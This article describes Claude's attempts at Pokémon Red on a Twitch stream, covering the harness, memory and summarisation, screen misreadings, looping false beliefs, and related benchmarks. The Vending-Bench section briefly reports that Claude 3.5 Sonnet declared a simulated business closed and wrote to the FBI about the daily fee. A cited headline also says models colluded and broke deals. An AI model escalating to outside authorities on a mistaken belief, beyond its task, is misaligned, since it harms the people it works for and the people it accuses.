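# Claude Plays Pokémon: how an AI agent looped, got stuck and misread the game

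## The stream, the game and the software around Claude

Claude Plays Pokémon is a Twitch live-streaming channel where Claude, Anthropic's large language model, plays the Game Boy game Pokémon Red. Anthropic started the channel in February 2025, the same week it released the Claude 3.7 Sonnet version of the model. Viewers can read a paragraph of the model's reasoning before each move. BGR's *Claude AI Playing Pokemon Red Might Be Your Next Twitch Obsession* quotes the channel's first description, which calls the stream an experiment in which Claude plays "entirely on its own", without the fixed rules of an ordinary game bot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck for days at a time and never finished the game. Several later models also failed, until Claude Opus 4.7 completed it in May 2026. Nearly all the evidence about these runs comes from viewers' records and Anthropic's posts and interviews, with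 very little from controlled experiments.

David Hershey, who works at Anthropic with customers who make agents, built the system. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many actions without a person directing each one. In June 2024, Hershey wanted an agent of his own to practise on. In MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), a podcast interview from the stream's first days, he recalled picking whatever would be the most fun. A colleague had already connected Claude to Pokémon as a small test. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* names another influence, Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 stream on which about 1.16 million people played the same game together by typing commands into the chat.

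The hobby gradually became a way to measure models. Hershey told Engadget that he wanted to understand how Claude handles work "over a very long period of time". Researchers call this kind of work a long-horizon task, meaning one that needs thousands of steps, each depending on earlier ones. Most tests of language models ask questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong. Hershey explained to MLOps Community that ten hours of work are much harder to mark, but that a game has built-in milestones, such as whether the player has beaten a gym leader after about ten hours. He retried the game with each major new model and posted clips to an internal Slack channel, which gained a following. In October 2024 he considered a public stream but dropped the idea, because the model of that time would have provided only about twelve hours of material.

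### The game

In Pokémon Red, the player travels through a fictional region, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them in battles against wild Pokémon and other trainers. A team holds up to six Pokémon, each with a level, a stock of health and at most four moves. To finish the game, the player must beat eight gym leaders in a mostly fixed order, earning a badge from each, then cross a last cave called Victory Road and win a final series of battles. The game waits for input at nearly every point, so taking a long time before each button press does no harm, and a language model can play despite being slow.

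Much of the difficulty for Claude came between battles. Caves and large buildings are mazes. Mt. Moon, the first big cave, has a few levels connected by ladders, and only the right ladders lead to the far side. Other obstacles require a particular item or move. Small trees block some paths until a Pokémon learns Cut, and locked doors in Silph Co., an office tower, open only with a key card that lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Some obstacles take several steps to clear. The cave Rock Tunnel is dark without the move Flash, and to get Flash a player must first catch ten species and then find the right person in an unremarkable building, as Hershey recounted in *Claude plays Pokemon*, a talk to developers. After the second gym, the player can't continue until they visit a character named Bill and talk to him.

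When all of a player's Pokémon faint in a battle, the player blacks out and returns to a Pokémon Center, a building that heals the team. The player keeps their badges and Pokémon. Because losing never ends the game, Claude's failures were mostly stuck states, long periods without progress.

### The benchmark of February 2025

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), a post published at the launch about the new model's ability to reason at length before answering, includes a chart of how far successive Sonnet models got in Pokémon Red. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the story begins. The player leaves by standing on a doormat and pressing down, and some people remember getting stuck there as children. The next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got out of the house and wandered, Hershey told MLOps Community, and its October 2024 update obtained a first Pokémon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet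 won three badges, the third after roughly 35,000 steps. A step is one cycle in which the model reads the current state, reasons and acts, labelled an "action" in the chart and called a turn in other sources.

Based on a count of about 12,000 steps after 48 hours of one run, one viewer estimated that 10,000 steps took about 40 hours. Hershey read 16,884 steps on the stream's counter after about three days, which is nearly the same rate, about one step every 15 seconds. If Anthropic's test ran at that speed, the three badges took around 140 hours. A person needs about 25 hours to finish the entire game, according to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a 2026 blog post about a later Claude model.

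The three-badge run was an internal test, separate from the public stream. Anthropic did not say in its post how many attempts it made. The same model's public runs look weaker in viewers' records. The second also ended at about 35,000 steps, but with two badges, and included 78 hours in Mt. Moon. Anthropic credited Claude 3.7 Sonnet with trying multiple strategies and questioning its earlier assumptions. Hershey was more guarded, telling Engadget that the model would still make a guess and act on it for hours, whereas its predecessors would have gone on forever.

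### One step of the harness

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it needs other software to play a game. This software, the harness, shows the model the game, carries out its button presses and stores its notes. The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates a Game Boy. Hershey has published a stripped-down version of the code. Its documentation, *Claude Plays Pokemon*, describes the basic cycle: the harness takes a screenshot, reads facts from the game's memory, sends both to Claude, receives an explanation and commands, executes the commands and starts again.

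The harness on the stream worked the same way with more parts. In one moment that Engadget describes, Claude is walking towards coordinates (24,24) when a wild Zubat, a bat-like Pokémon, interrupts it. The harness assembles a prompt from descriptions of the available tools, standing instructions, the model's notes, a summary of earlier play and the recent history of actions and results. Claude responds with a short paragraph, here a decision to flee and save its resources, followed by a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness can execute. The harness presses the button in the emulator, then returns a new screenshot and game-state text for the next step. The text gives the location and coordinates, the money, badges and items, and the level, health and moves of each Pokémon, which the harness reads directly from the game's memory.

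The standing instructions were mostly advice on using the tools, with reminders to rely on the notes and to distrust remembered facts about Pokémon. Hershey told MLOps Community that Anthropic had not trained Claude on the game, but its general training had covered plenty of writing about Pokémon, and it knew the gym leaders' names and order.

In its original form the harness offered three tools.

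- The emulator tool takes a list of buttons, such as "up, up, right", and presses them in order.
- The notes tool adds, edits or deletes entries in a store of text that the model writes for itself. Hershey called this store the knowledge base.
- The navigator takes the coordinates of a place on the current screen, works out which tiles the character can walk on, finds the shortest path and presses the buttons for it. If no path exists, it returns an error message.

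The emulator tool gives Claude a picture only after the whole list of button presses has run. In *Claude plays Pokemon*, Hershey compared this to ordering 500 presses and closing one's eyes until they are over. Claude would plan to press A until a conversation ended, press it too many times and start the conversation again. It once overwrote one of a Pokémon's useful moves this way. To address this, Hershey stated in the standing instructions that Claude would not see anything between the presses in a sequence.

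Hershey added the navigator after watching Claude fail to walk where it wanted to go. The model was poor at judging its character's position relative to its destination, and did somewhat better when it only had to name the destination. The navigator works only within the visible screen, so it can take the character around a corner but cannot find the way through a cave. Hershey described it to MLOps Community as the only real simplification in the system, which understates the help Claude gets from the game-state text. He told Engadget he had included that text so that misreading the screen would confuse Claude less. It is unclear how much the navigator helped. A researcher who ran the published starter code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports in *Research Notes* that the model hardly ever used the tool after it became available.

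### Summarisation, notes and the critic

A model's context window is the amount of text and images it can take into account at one time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the limit was 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Three days of play produced more than 16,000 screenshots, so the harness had to discard most of what the model had seen.

About every 30 steps, Claude wrote a summary of what had happened, and the harness deleted the full history and started a new one with that summary. Hershey likened the pattern to an accordion. At one summary per 30 steps, the first three days contained more than 550 of these resets. A fact that appeared only in a summary was lost unless Claude repeated it in each later summary, but a summary that kept everything would have grown too long.

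Claude used the notes to store facts it would need much later. They had sections for the current status, progress in the game, objectives and inventory. The harness put the notes into every prompt, so summarisation left them untouched, and only Claude could change them. Hershey told MLOps Community he was not sure this was the best design.

One viewer's copy of the notes from Cerulean City, the town after Mt. Moon, illustrates the division. Claude had recorded which team members were injured, where it had picked up a useful item on the road, the coordinates of several buildings and a plan to heal before looking for the gym. The next summarisation would keep all of that but remove the screenshots of the town, the exact button presses and most of the reasoning behind each entry. The notes also placed the character in front of the Pokémon Center, when it was outside an ordinary house. Claude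 discovered this a few steps later, when it tried to enter and nothing happened. If the history had been cleared first, Claude would have resumed play with the wrong location recorded as fact and no earlier screenshot to check it against.

The harness included a critic, a second Claude instance that reviewed the notes after each summarisation. It looked for contradictions, outdated entries and gaps, and sent comments to the Claude playing the game, which then corrected the notes or left them unchanged. The critic also commented on the player's conduct and tried to keep it from getting stuck.

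### A simple harness, and a changing one

Hershey told Engadget that he could have programmed a route to take Claude to the end of the game, but that would have tested only whether the model follows instructions, which he already knew it did well. He wanted to prepare the model as little as possible and see what it worked out by itself. Voyager, a 2023 Nvidia project in which a language model played Minecraft, took a different approach. Latent Space's *How Claude 3.7 Plays Pokémon* attributes Voyager's progress more to the framework around the model than to the model's quality. Hershey tried Voyager's design and a few other published ones, then wrote his own, partly because he learns best by building things himself.

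He removed parts of the harness over time. He told MLOps Community that his most common change with each new model was to delete instructions he had written to prevent an older model's mistakes, and the new model usually played better without them. He had built the remaining tools to help Claude after watching it struggle, so every result from the stream depends on both the model and the harness.

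The harness has also changed from one model to the next, which makes the models harder to compare. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, updating the notes took a separate call to the model. The Claude 4 models could press a button and update the notes in the same call, as Hershey explained in *Claude plays Pokemon*, so a single step could include more. For Opus 4.5, he changed the navigator to avoid floor tiles that spin or teleport the character, according to an excerpt from the project's list of changes that Levine posted on the forum LessWrong. By the time Opus 4.7 finished the game, Hershey had removed the critic and some visual hints, added tools for zooming in and storing screenshots, and allowed longer sequences of presses per step. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), a post that Julian Bradshaw edited and a friend mostly wrote, covers that run. A commenter on the post points out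 that full runs are too long and expensive for rigorous testing, and that nobody knows for certain how the earlier models would have done with the newer harness.

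## How Claude misread the screen

Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* quotes Hershey telling Ars Technica that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "still not particularly good at understanding what's on the screen at all". Viewers could watch it walk into walls. It did much better with the text-based parts of the game, including battles. In NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, Julian Togelius, a professor at the university, also lists reading the screen as the first difficulty, because a language model has to work out what the pixels mean before it can play.

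A Game Boy screen measures 160 by 144 pixels and shows ten columns and nine rows of squares, so a person or a small tree gets only 16 by 16 pixels. Human players imagine the missing detail, as Engadget points out, but AI systems of that time generally struggled with pixel art.

### From a misread square to a false explanation

The bedroom where the game begins is a simple example. *Research Notes* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 on an extended version of Hershey's published code. The stairs out of the bedroom are in the back right corner, but all three models usually reported that they were in the lower left, where there is a bed, or in the lower right, where there is a plant. When the models walked there, nothing happened. They typically wandered around the room for another 50 to 70 steps before stepping on the real stairs, more or less by accident.

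A person who walks into a bed sees the character stop and hears a bump, but Claude's only sign of failure is a new picture that looks like the last one. Claude often blamed such failures on something other than its own reading of the screen. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a viewer's post about the early runs, describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet inching along solid cave walls, looking for exits that could not be there, and complaining that the game might be broken. In Cerulean City, Claude decided that the gym was a burgled house from elsewhere in the city and that the game's memory must be mistaken.

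Another viewer noticed that Claude often mistook its own character for someone else, which makes any directions it works out from the character's position wrong. The same viewer is the source of the notes from Cerulean City in which an ordinary house is mistaken for the Pokémon Center. According to those notes, Claude had earlier made the same mistake with the bike shop.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, a study of an agent that plays Pac-Man, set out how such an error can last. They divide each step *t* into three functions, given here in slightly simplified form:

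- Perception, z_t = V(o_t), turns the screen o_t into a reading of it, such as which squares are walls.
- State maintenance, m_t = U(m_{t−1}, z_t, e_t), updates the agent's record of the game from its previous record, the new reading and the feedback e_t from its last action.
- Decision, a_t = π(o_t, m_t), chooses an action from the screen and the record.

Claude's record of the game is its recent history and its notes. Each record builds on the one before, so a wrong reading can remain after the screen has changed. Feedback can correct the record only if the model treats a failed action as evidence against its reading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was noticeably better at this than the other two models in *Research Notes*. The researcher watched o3 insist for 800 steps, at a cost of about $100, that there was a Pokémon Center where there wasn't one.

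### What game-state text and the navigator fixed

With game-state text, Claude doesn't have to judge some things by eye, especially its location. Without the location line, the models in *Research Notes* freely made up a location and acted on it. Even with the line, they often argued that it was clearly wrong. The researcher suppressed this only by adding a stern instruction that the location came straight from the game's memory and that the model must trust it absolutely.

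Other developers give their models similar help. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a Pokémon agent that received information from the game's memory along with the screenshot. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* examined nine open-source harnesses and found only one that gave the model nothing but screenshots. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026) still gave the models playing Pokémon Red a coordinate grid, a map of walkable squares, and instructions that described the location line as reliable.

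Claude may have its exact coordinates and still mistake the house in front of it for a Pokémon Center, because coordinates do not identify the objects on the screen. The researcher coloured impassable squares red and passable ones cyan. This reduced the errors, but the models still mistook open ground for a building and walked up and down looking for its door. Sometimes they tried to walk through a red square.

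The navigator has a similar limit, because it finds the shortest route but Claude must choose the destination. If Claude picks the wrong building, the navigator takes it there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had trouble naming the square it meant until the researcher printed the coordinates on the screenshot.

### Objects unseen, overlooked and imagined

Claude Opus 4.5, which began its run in late 2025, could find doors and recognised gyms and Pokémon Centers as soon as they appeared, according to a viewer who wrote the main accounts of the Opus runs based on watching the stream and reading Claude's displayed reasoning. The viewer still reported three kinds of visual error.

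Opus 4.5 apparently did not see some objects. In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches that look like small circles. The viewer concluded that Opus 4.5 could not see the switches and was pushing boulders without knowing where they should go. Opus 4.5 was still in Victory Road two weeks later, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and restarted the game. According to *Research Notes*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly could not distinguish the small tree it needed to remove with Cut from ordinary trees.

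Opus 4.5 could recognise such a tree, but while searching for something else it overlooked the one blocking the way to the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader. For about four days and 8,000 steps, it walked around the top of the gym looking for an open path. It tried to walk through walls and, knowing that Cut had something to do with getting in, tried to cut through the gym's roof. Once it passed the tree in plain view, then noticed it minutes later on the way back, after it had given up on finding an open path. Eventually it left to do other things, and when it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once.

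Something similar happened in the Team Rocket Hideout, the underground base of a criminal gang. The only way forward was to Claude's left, over two arrow tiles, which spin the character along. Claude knew its goal lay to the right. It stood at this spot dozens of times but seemed to notice the arrows fewer than five times.

In the same hideout, after hours of looking for the elevator, Opus 4.5 also began to report elevators in several places where there were none. Once it identified a plain grey wall as the elevator, although it had seen the real one earlier. The real elevator looks more like a rug, which would explain why Claude missed it but not why it mistook a wall for one.

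The viewer attributed both the overlooked and the imagined objects to the model's attention mechanisms, which determine how much each part of the input influences the result. The viewer suggested that these mechanisms filter out whatever seems irrelevant to the current goal before it reaches the part of the model that makes decisions. This conjecture fits the tree and the arrows, but nobody has examined the model's internal workings during these episodes, and a badly chosen search strategy could produce much of the same behaviour.

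More recent models make a related error outside games. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, describes an example of "prior substitution", in which a model reports what it expects instead of what is in the picture. Asked to copy a misspelled word, the model noticed the misspelling but still wrote the correct spelling. The study examined failures of four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, but did not measure how common this error is.

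### The key in Silph Co.

Poor vision and a false belief together caused Opus 4.5's longest delay up to that point. The Card Key, which opens the locked doors of Silph Co., lies on the floor, but Opus 4.5 had become convinced that items on the ground were worthless and walked past them. The viewer had not seen this belief in any other Claude model.

It also consistently failed to see them, even though the harness marked each item or person on the screen with a small text label. The few times Claude noticed the Card Key, it often dismissed it as an unimportant character. Claude also struggled to keep track of where it had looked, because the building has many floors. It spent weeks checking and rechecking floors for the key while convinced that what it needed was not an item on the ground.

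Viewers wrote a sea shanty about the elevator, and many had given up hope by the time Opus 4.5 picked up the key for no apparent reason. It had spent just over 50,000 steps in the building, compared with 29,000 in the entire game before reaching it.

Better vision alone might not have saved much time here. The label was available for Claude to read, and Claude sometimes saw the key, but it had no reason to pick the key up.

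### What Opus 4.6 saw in Victory Road

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road after about 30,000 steps, far sooner than Opus 4.5, and then spent months on the boulder puzzles. The viewer who wrote the main accounts attributed the delay to poor vision, as with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. Later puzzles had too many possible squares for that, and the model's output began to express doubt that there was a switch.

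Another close follower of the stream disagreed, commenting that Opus 4.6 did see that the switch tile looked different from the rest but showed strangely little interest in it. According to the commenter, it often assumed the tile was an item, and at other times dismissed it as floor decoration. Sometimes it wrote that the tile might be a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. It also made a note of what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory. The commenter recalled, with less certainty, that Opus 4.5 could see the tile too.

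The commenter argued that a child playing in the 1990s did not know what the switches looked like either, but that anyone looking for a place to put a boulder should first try the one walkable tile that looks different. Opus 4.6 sometimes had this idea, then got distracted by a ladder or went back to testing random positions. The commenter therefore attributed the failure mainly to reasoning and strategy, and partly to visual memory.

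The commenter's account of whether Opus 4.6 could see the tile at all is more convincing, because it describes particular things that Claude wrote, whereas the main account is by someone who admitted to not having followed this run very closely. Vision probably still mattered, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in and finished the game. A model may notice that a tile is different but see it too poorly to tell what it is.

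### Measurements of screen reading

Controlled tests can separate reading the screen from deciding what to do. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on twelve video games, including the opening of Pokémon Red. A model's Pokémon score is the percentage of twelve milestones it reaches, from leaving the first house to beating the first gym leader. In the main test, the models received the game's state only as text, including a map of walkable squares and a list of nearby objects with their coordinates. They could also use tools that walk to an object and interact with it. For three models, the researchers also tried adding the screenshot.

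| Player | Text only | Text and screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.9 | not tested |
| Human novices (playing normally) | 86.1 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.9 | 41.7 |
| o3-mini | 0.0 | not tested |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one more milestone on average with a screenshot than with text alone. Its text-only score varied by more than that between runs, so the gain may be due to chance. Even with a correct description of its surroundings, Claude missed about four of the twelve milestones, so misreading the screen cannot explain all its difficulties.

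OpenAI's o3-mini did not leave the first house. Park and colleagues observed that it kept moving down, probably because it wrongly assumed the exit was there. Claude similarly searched a wall for a cave exit, but o3-mini had no picture to misread.

The researchers tested models with screenshots alone in five games where the text and the picture hold the same information. They left out Pokémon because its text contains facts that are not on the screen. All five models they compared ranked lower on average with only the picture. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in the farming game Stardew Valley fell from 53.6 to zero.

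Tests from 2026 still show many errors, although mostly in smaller models. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave models 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games, including Pokémon Red, with only the raw screen as input. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3%. The models were fairly good at using menus but often failed when they had to approach and interact with an object or character. In *Mastering PokeGym* (2026), agents playing a Pokémon game for the Nintendo Switch treated background scenery as walkable and ignored the edges of small objects. That game doesn't use coarse pixel art, so such art cannot be the only cause of these mistakes.

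Ashok and colleagues say other models finished full games because their harnesses read the game's memory. That explanation does not apply to Claude Fable 5, which finished the remake Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone in 2026.

Training a model on a particular game helps it read the screen a good deal better. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy the entire Pac-Man map from a screenshot, and counted a copy as correct only if every square was right. After training on mazes of one size, the model got 48.2% of 531 screenshots right. Training on several sizes raised this to 75.5%, and further training on how to answer raised it to 80.4%, which still left errors in about one copy in five.

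Noticing that an action has failed also seems to help, though less. Ashok and colleagues had a model describe what changed on the screen after each action, and warned it of a possible loop if nothing had changed. Across three games, the model completed an average of 25.4% of tasks with these descriptions and 21.8% with no record of its recent actions.

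## How false notes and repeated plans kept Claude stuck

A mistake that Claude noticed within a few steps did little harm, but one that it wrote into its notes could delay it for days. In Cerulean City, the way south leads through the back of a burgled house. According to *Research Notes*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked this house as "explored" without looking at the back half, and then failed to find the exit for days.

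The harness's design helps explain why such a mistake lasted. Once summarisation had removed the screenshots of the house, Claude still had the entry in its notes but not the evidence for it, and it used the entry to decide where to search. A failed search elsewhere in the city should have made Claude doubt the entry, but it treated the entry as settled and kept searching elsewhere.

Claude had a similar problem with the S.S. Anne, a ship that the player must board. After reading the game's instruction to walk "up the gangplank", it made a note to press up near the ship, but it needed to walk down. Other models also trusted what they had written. In *Research Notes*, OpenAI's o3 got the coordinates of the first Pokémon slightly wrong and spent hundreds of steps in the wrong part of a small laboratory. All three models in that test knew that the player first meets Professor Oak in the grass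 outside town, but they still often mistook a laboratory assistant for him and spent hundreds of steps trying to make the meeting happen.

Correct notes did not always help either. A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* watched Claude record that it had thoroughly checked a wall in Mt. Moon for passages, then check it again whenever the wall came into view. Claude also preferred places that its notes mentioned often. It once reached a ladder it had rarely visited, then immediately went back to see where a ladder it had already seen hundreds of times led.

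### Mt. Moon and the blackouts

Claude's second public run took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon, or roughly 19,000 steps and more than 600 summarisations at the stream's usual pace. Julian Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (March 2025) describes Claude trying to talk to trainers it had already beaten and repeatedly choosing an obvious wrong route because it was shorter than the right one. Hershey acknowledged to The Information, a technology news site, that Mt. Moon had shown Claude was not yet good at finding efficient paths.

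For the third run, Claude had a new memory system of short-term and long-term text files that it could edit and archive. Bradshaw quotes a friend who thought this improved Claude's navigation. But Claude was still in Mt. Moon after 24 hours, and about an hour later it lost a battle and blacked out. It reappeared at the Pokémon Center outside the entrance, wrongly concluded that it had already crossed the cave, and deleted all its notes on the route through.

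Claude now had to reach Cerulean City from the wrong side of the cave. It knew that Route 4 leads to the city, but the road has that name on both sides of Mt. Moon. According to the commenter who described the ladders, Claude inferred that it could follow Route 4 all the way without going underground. It spent long hours looking for this path in a blank rock wall. The location line in the game-state text probably didn't help, since it would show the same name on either side.

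Claude still wandered into the cave from time to time. Whenever it was making real progress towards the far exit, it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint so that it would return to the Pokémon Center and could keep looking for the path. This was sensible if the path existed. Claude believed the cave was a detour, so it took going deeper as a sign that it was getting more lost.

Claude's deliberate blackouts got it out of Mt. Moon, but always on the side where it had entered. Engadget presented them as one of the model's more novel solutions and a sign that it had become better at trying new strategies, while the commenter called them part of a "delusional loop". The commenter's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why Claude kept blacking out, although it rests on one viewer's reading of the model's displayed reasoning.

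*The Blackout Strategy*, an essay by another viewer, Justis Mills, connects the episode to Claude's ability to set its own intermediate goals in files. In a summary under Bradshaw's post, Mills compared the blackouts to hill climbing, a search method that accepts only small improvements and can get stuck on a low hill because every step from there leads down. Blacking out solved the immediate problem of being lost in a cave, and any better plan would have required Claude to go back in. Mills argued that this was not misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. Mills expected similar agents to settle into a bad routine like this almost every time, and thought that adding to the harness was as likely to hurt as to help.

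The commenter put Claude's chances of questioning its belief at "basically zero". But after the critic recognised that Claude was in a loop, Claude decided to go through Mt. Moon, and it reached Cerulean City after about 69 hours in and around the cave. The critic had been part of the harness all along. If it reviewed the notes about every 30 steps, it did so about 350 times between the first blackout and Claude's escape. *Research Notes* reports that a critic later added to a similar harness helped on balance, but sometimes adopted a false belief from the player and passed it on.

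Claude soon got stuck in Mt. Moon again. By the time of *Research Notes*, it had a Diglett, a Pokémon that can dig the player out of a cave. It had entered, got lost and dug its way back to the start more than 100 times.

### Bill and the southern wall

The second run ended because Claude never worked out that it needed to talk to Bill. Bradshaw describes it walking in circles and entering the same buildings without trying anything new.

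The commenter who wrote about the blackouts says that by the end of what they call the first run, Claude's notes were almost entirely false, both about how far it had got and about what to do next, and it kept searching the southern wall of Cerulean City. The stream's administrator remarked that some runs are just cursed and asked viewers to vote on whether to reset the game.

These are probably two accounts of the same run. The commenter counts the blackout run as the second, while Bradshaw and Engadget count it as the third. Bradshaw describes the real first run as little more than a test, so the commenter may have left it out. The details also fit, since a player who skipped Bill could search the southern edge of the city forever.

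### From transcripts to tactical notes

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide for developers, compares the notes of two models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model before 3.7, was still in the second town and had 31 files, mostly of what characters in the game said. Two were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and in one it wrote that it was "crucial" to know which caterpillar is poisonous.

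Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and kept 10 files, sorted into directories. One file listed lessons from its own failures, such as how to beat a troublesome Pokémon before it could put the team to sleep. Another entry recorded that a wall was solid, with the exact coordinates Claude had checked and the step number. An entry like this is easier to correct than one that says "explored", because Claude can see exactly what it covers.

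The comparison involves one run of each model, and Anthropic chose the examples. The notes may also have improved partly because of progress in the game, since a model stuck in the second town has little to write about except conversations. Anthropic's figures from BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for answers, are better evidence that models have learned what to keep. With the same setup for summarising earlier work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43%, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. A larger budget for summarising did not improve Sonnet 4.5's score.

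Good notes helped Claude recover from some mistakes. On its first visit to the Safari Zone, a large park, Opus 4.5 left behind an item it would need to push the boulders in Victory Road. When it realised this much later, it quickly found its way back by following its notes. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, a viewer's post from early 2026, argues that the same mistake would have ended the run for many earlier models.

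False notes still caused long delays. In the Pokémon Mansion, where switches open and close barriers, Opus 4.5 could not work out which barriers a switch affected and kept writing down wrong conclusions. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* reports that Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps there. Opus 4.6 had a correct description of the floor switches in Victory Road, but deleted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had deleted its Mt. Moon notes because it thought it had finished with the cave, but Opus 4.6 was still in the middle of the puzzles.

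### Similar breakdowns in Vending-Bench

The stream shows one run at a time, so it is hard to tell bad luck from a persistent weakness. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) measured breakdowns over repeated runs of a simpler task, managing a simulated vending machine business. Each model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders goods from suppliers by email and instructs a second agent to stock the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the model cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the model's net worth at the end, including unsold goods.

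The model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes in three kinds of storage. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the task once, for five hours.

| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped (mean) | Day memory filled (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
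| Human | $844 | $844 | still selling on day 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the person on average but sold nothing in its worst run. Most breakdowns began when the model read an expected delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. When it could not stock the machine, it looked for some other explanation, although waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

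In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided after this error that the business had failed, and announced its closure. When it noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Like Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it suspected that the game was broken, it kept its belief and blamed the contradiction on something else. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash had given up, but eventually noticed the date on an old email, realised that its goods had arrived and began selling again.

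Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.167 across nine models) between the day a model's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory, and they concluded that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns. This is good evidence that long inputs are not the main cause, but it does not rule out forgetting, since a model starts to lose old messages only once its memory is full. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose sales stopped on average 24 days before its memory filled. Vending-Bench has no summarisation step, so a model can get stuck on a false belief without one.

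Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, has since made the test harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in that time. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a version where three models compete on the same street. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average final balance of $11,182. The rules differ too much for a direct comparison with 2025, but a model would struggle to average that much if its runs still regularly collapsed in the first weeks.

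### The dispute over the cause

Bradshaw attributed Claude's failures to missing executive function, the ability to set goals, prioritise them, pay attention to them and change them when necessary. Much of his argument comes from a quoted friend who had watched a lot of the stream. The friend noticed that Claude could train its Pokémon or move forward, but not both at once, and that it never decided halfway through a cave that its team was too weak and it should turn back to train. The friend guessed that one piece of human advice per hour would have got Claude ten times further. Bradshaw concluded that human-level AI would probably need a new paradigm to arrive within two years.

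Bradshaw wrote that Claude played worse than a six-year-old and that the average person finishes the game in 26 hours. Some commenters objected to the comparison. One had been unable to leave the first room at eight or nine, and the reporter for The Information had got stuck in Mt. Moon at eight. The 26-hour figure comes from a website where players enter their own completion times, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. Bradshaw replied that Claude never gives up and knows a great deal about the game, so committed players are a fair comparison.

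The objection is right about the average person, but even a player who took twice the usual time would finish the whole game in less than the 78 hours Claude spent in one cave. Another commenter had played similar games as a child without understanding English, and for a while believed false things, such as that healing potions do nothing. But after failing in much the same way about five times, this player would suspect that something was wrong and start trying other things. Children seem to abandon such false beliefs much sooner than Claude did.

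Other commenters blamed the harness, which Hershey deliberately kept simple. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a near-identical version of the game, with a harness that gave it more help. Models of that generation could therefore get past these obstacles with enough support. But one commenter argued that success with support designed anew for each task is weak evidence of Claude's own intelligence. Extra tools also did not always help. In *Research Notes*, models could attach permanent labels to places on the map, which stopped them from losing track of the Pokémon Center, but a wrong label occasionally misled them for hundreds of steps. Marking every square they had visited did little to make them explore new ones.

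Claude's lack of lasting memory also helps explain why it stayed stuck. One commenter compared it to the main character of the film *Memento*, who forgets everything he hasn't written down. *Research Notes* points out that a model without memory also can't tell how long something has taken, so it may not record the solution to a puzzle that took days. This could be why repeated failures had no more effect on Claude than a single one.

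Yet better memory alone did not get Claude unstuck. The new memory files only shortened its time in Mt. Moon from 78 hours to 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Research Notes*, o3 remembered its history best but was the worst at letting go of its mistakes. Opus 4.5 still depended on notes, but it crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps.

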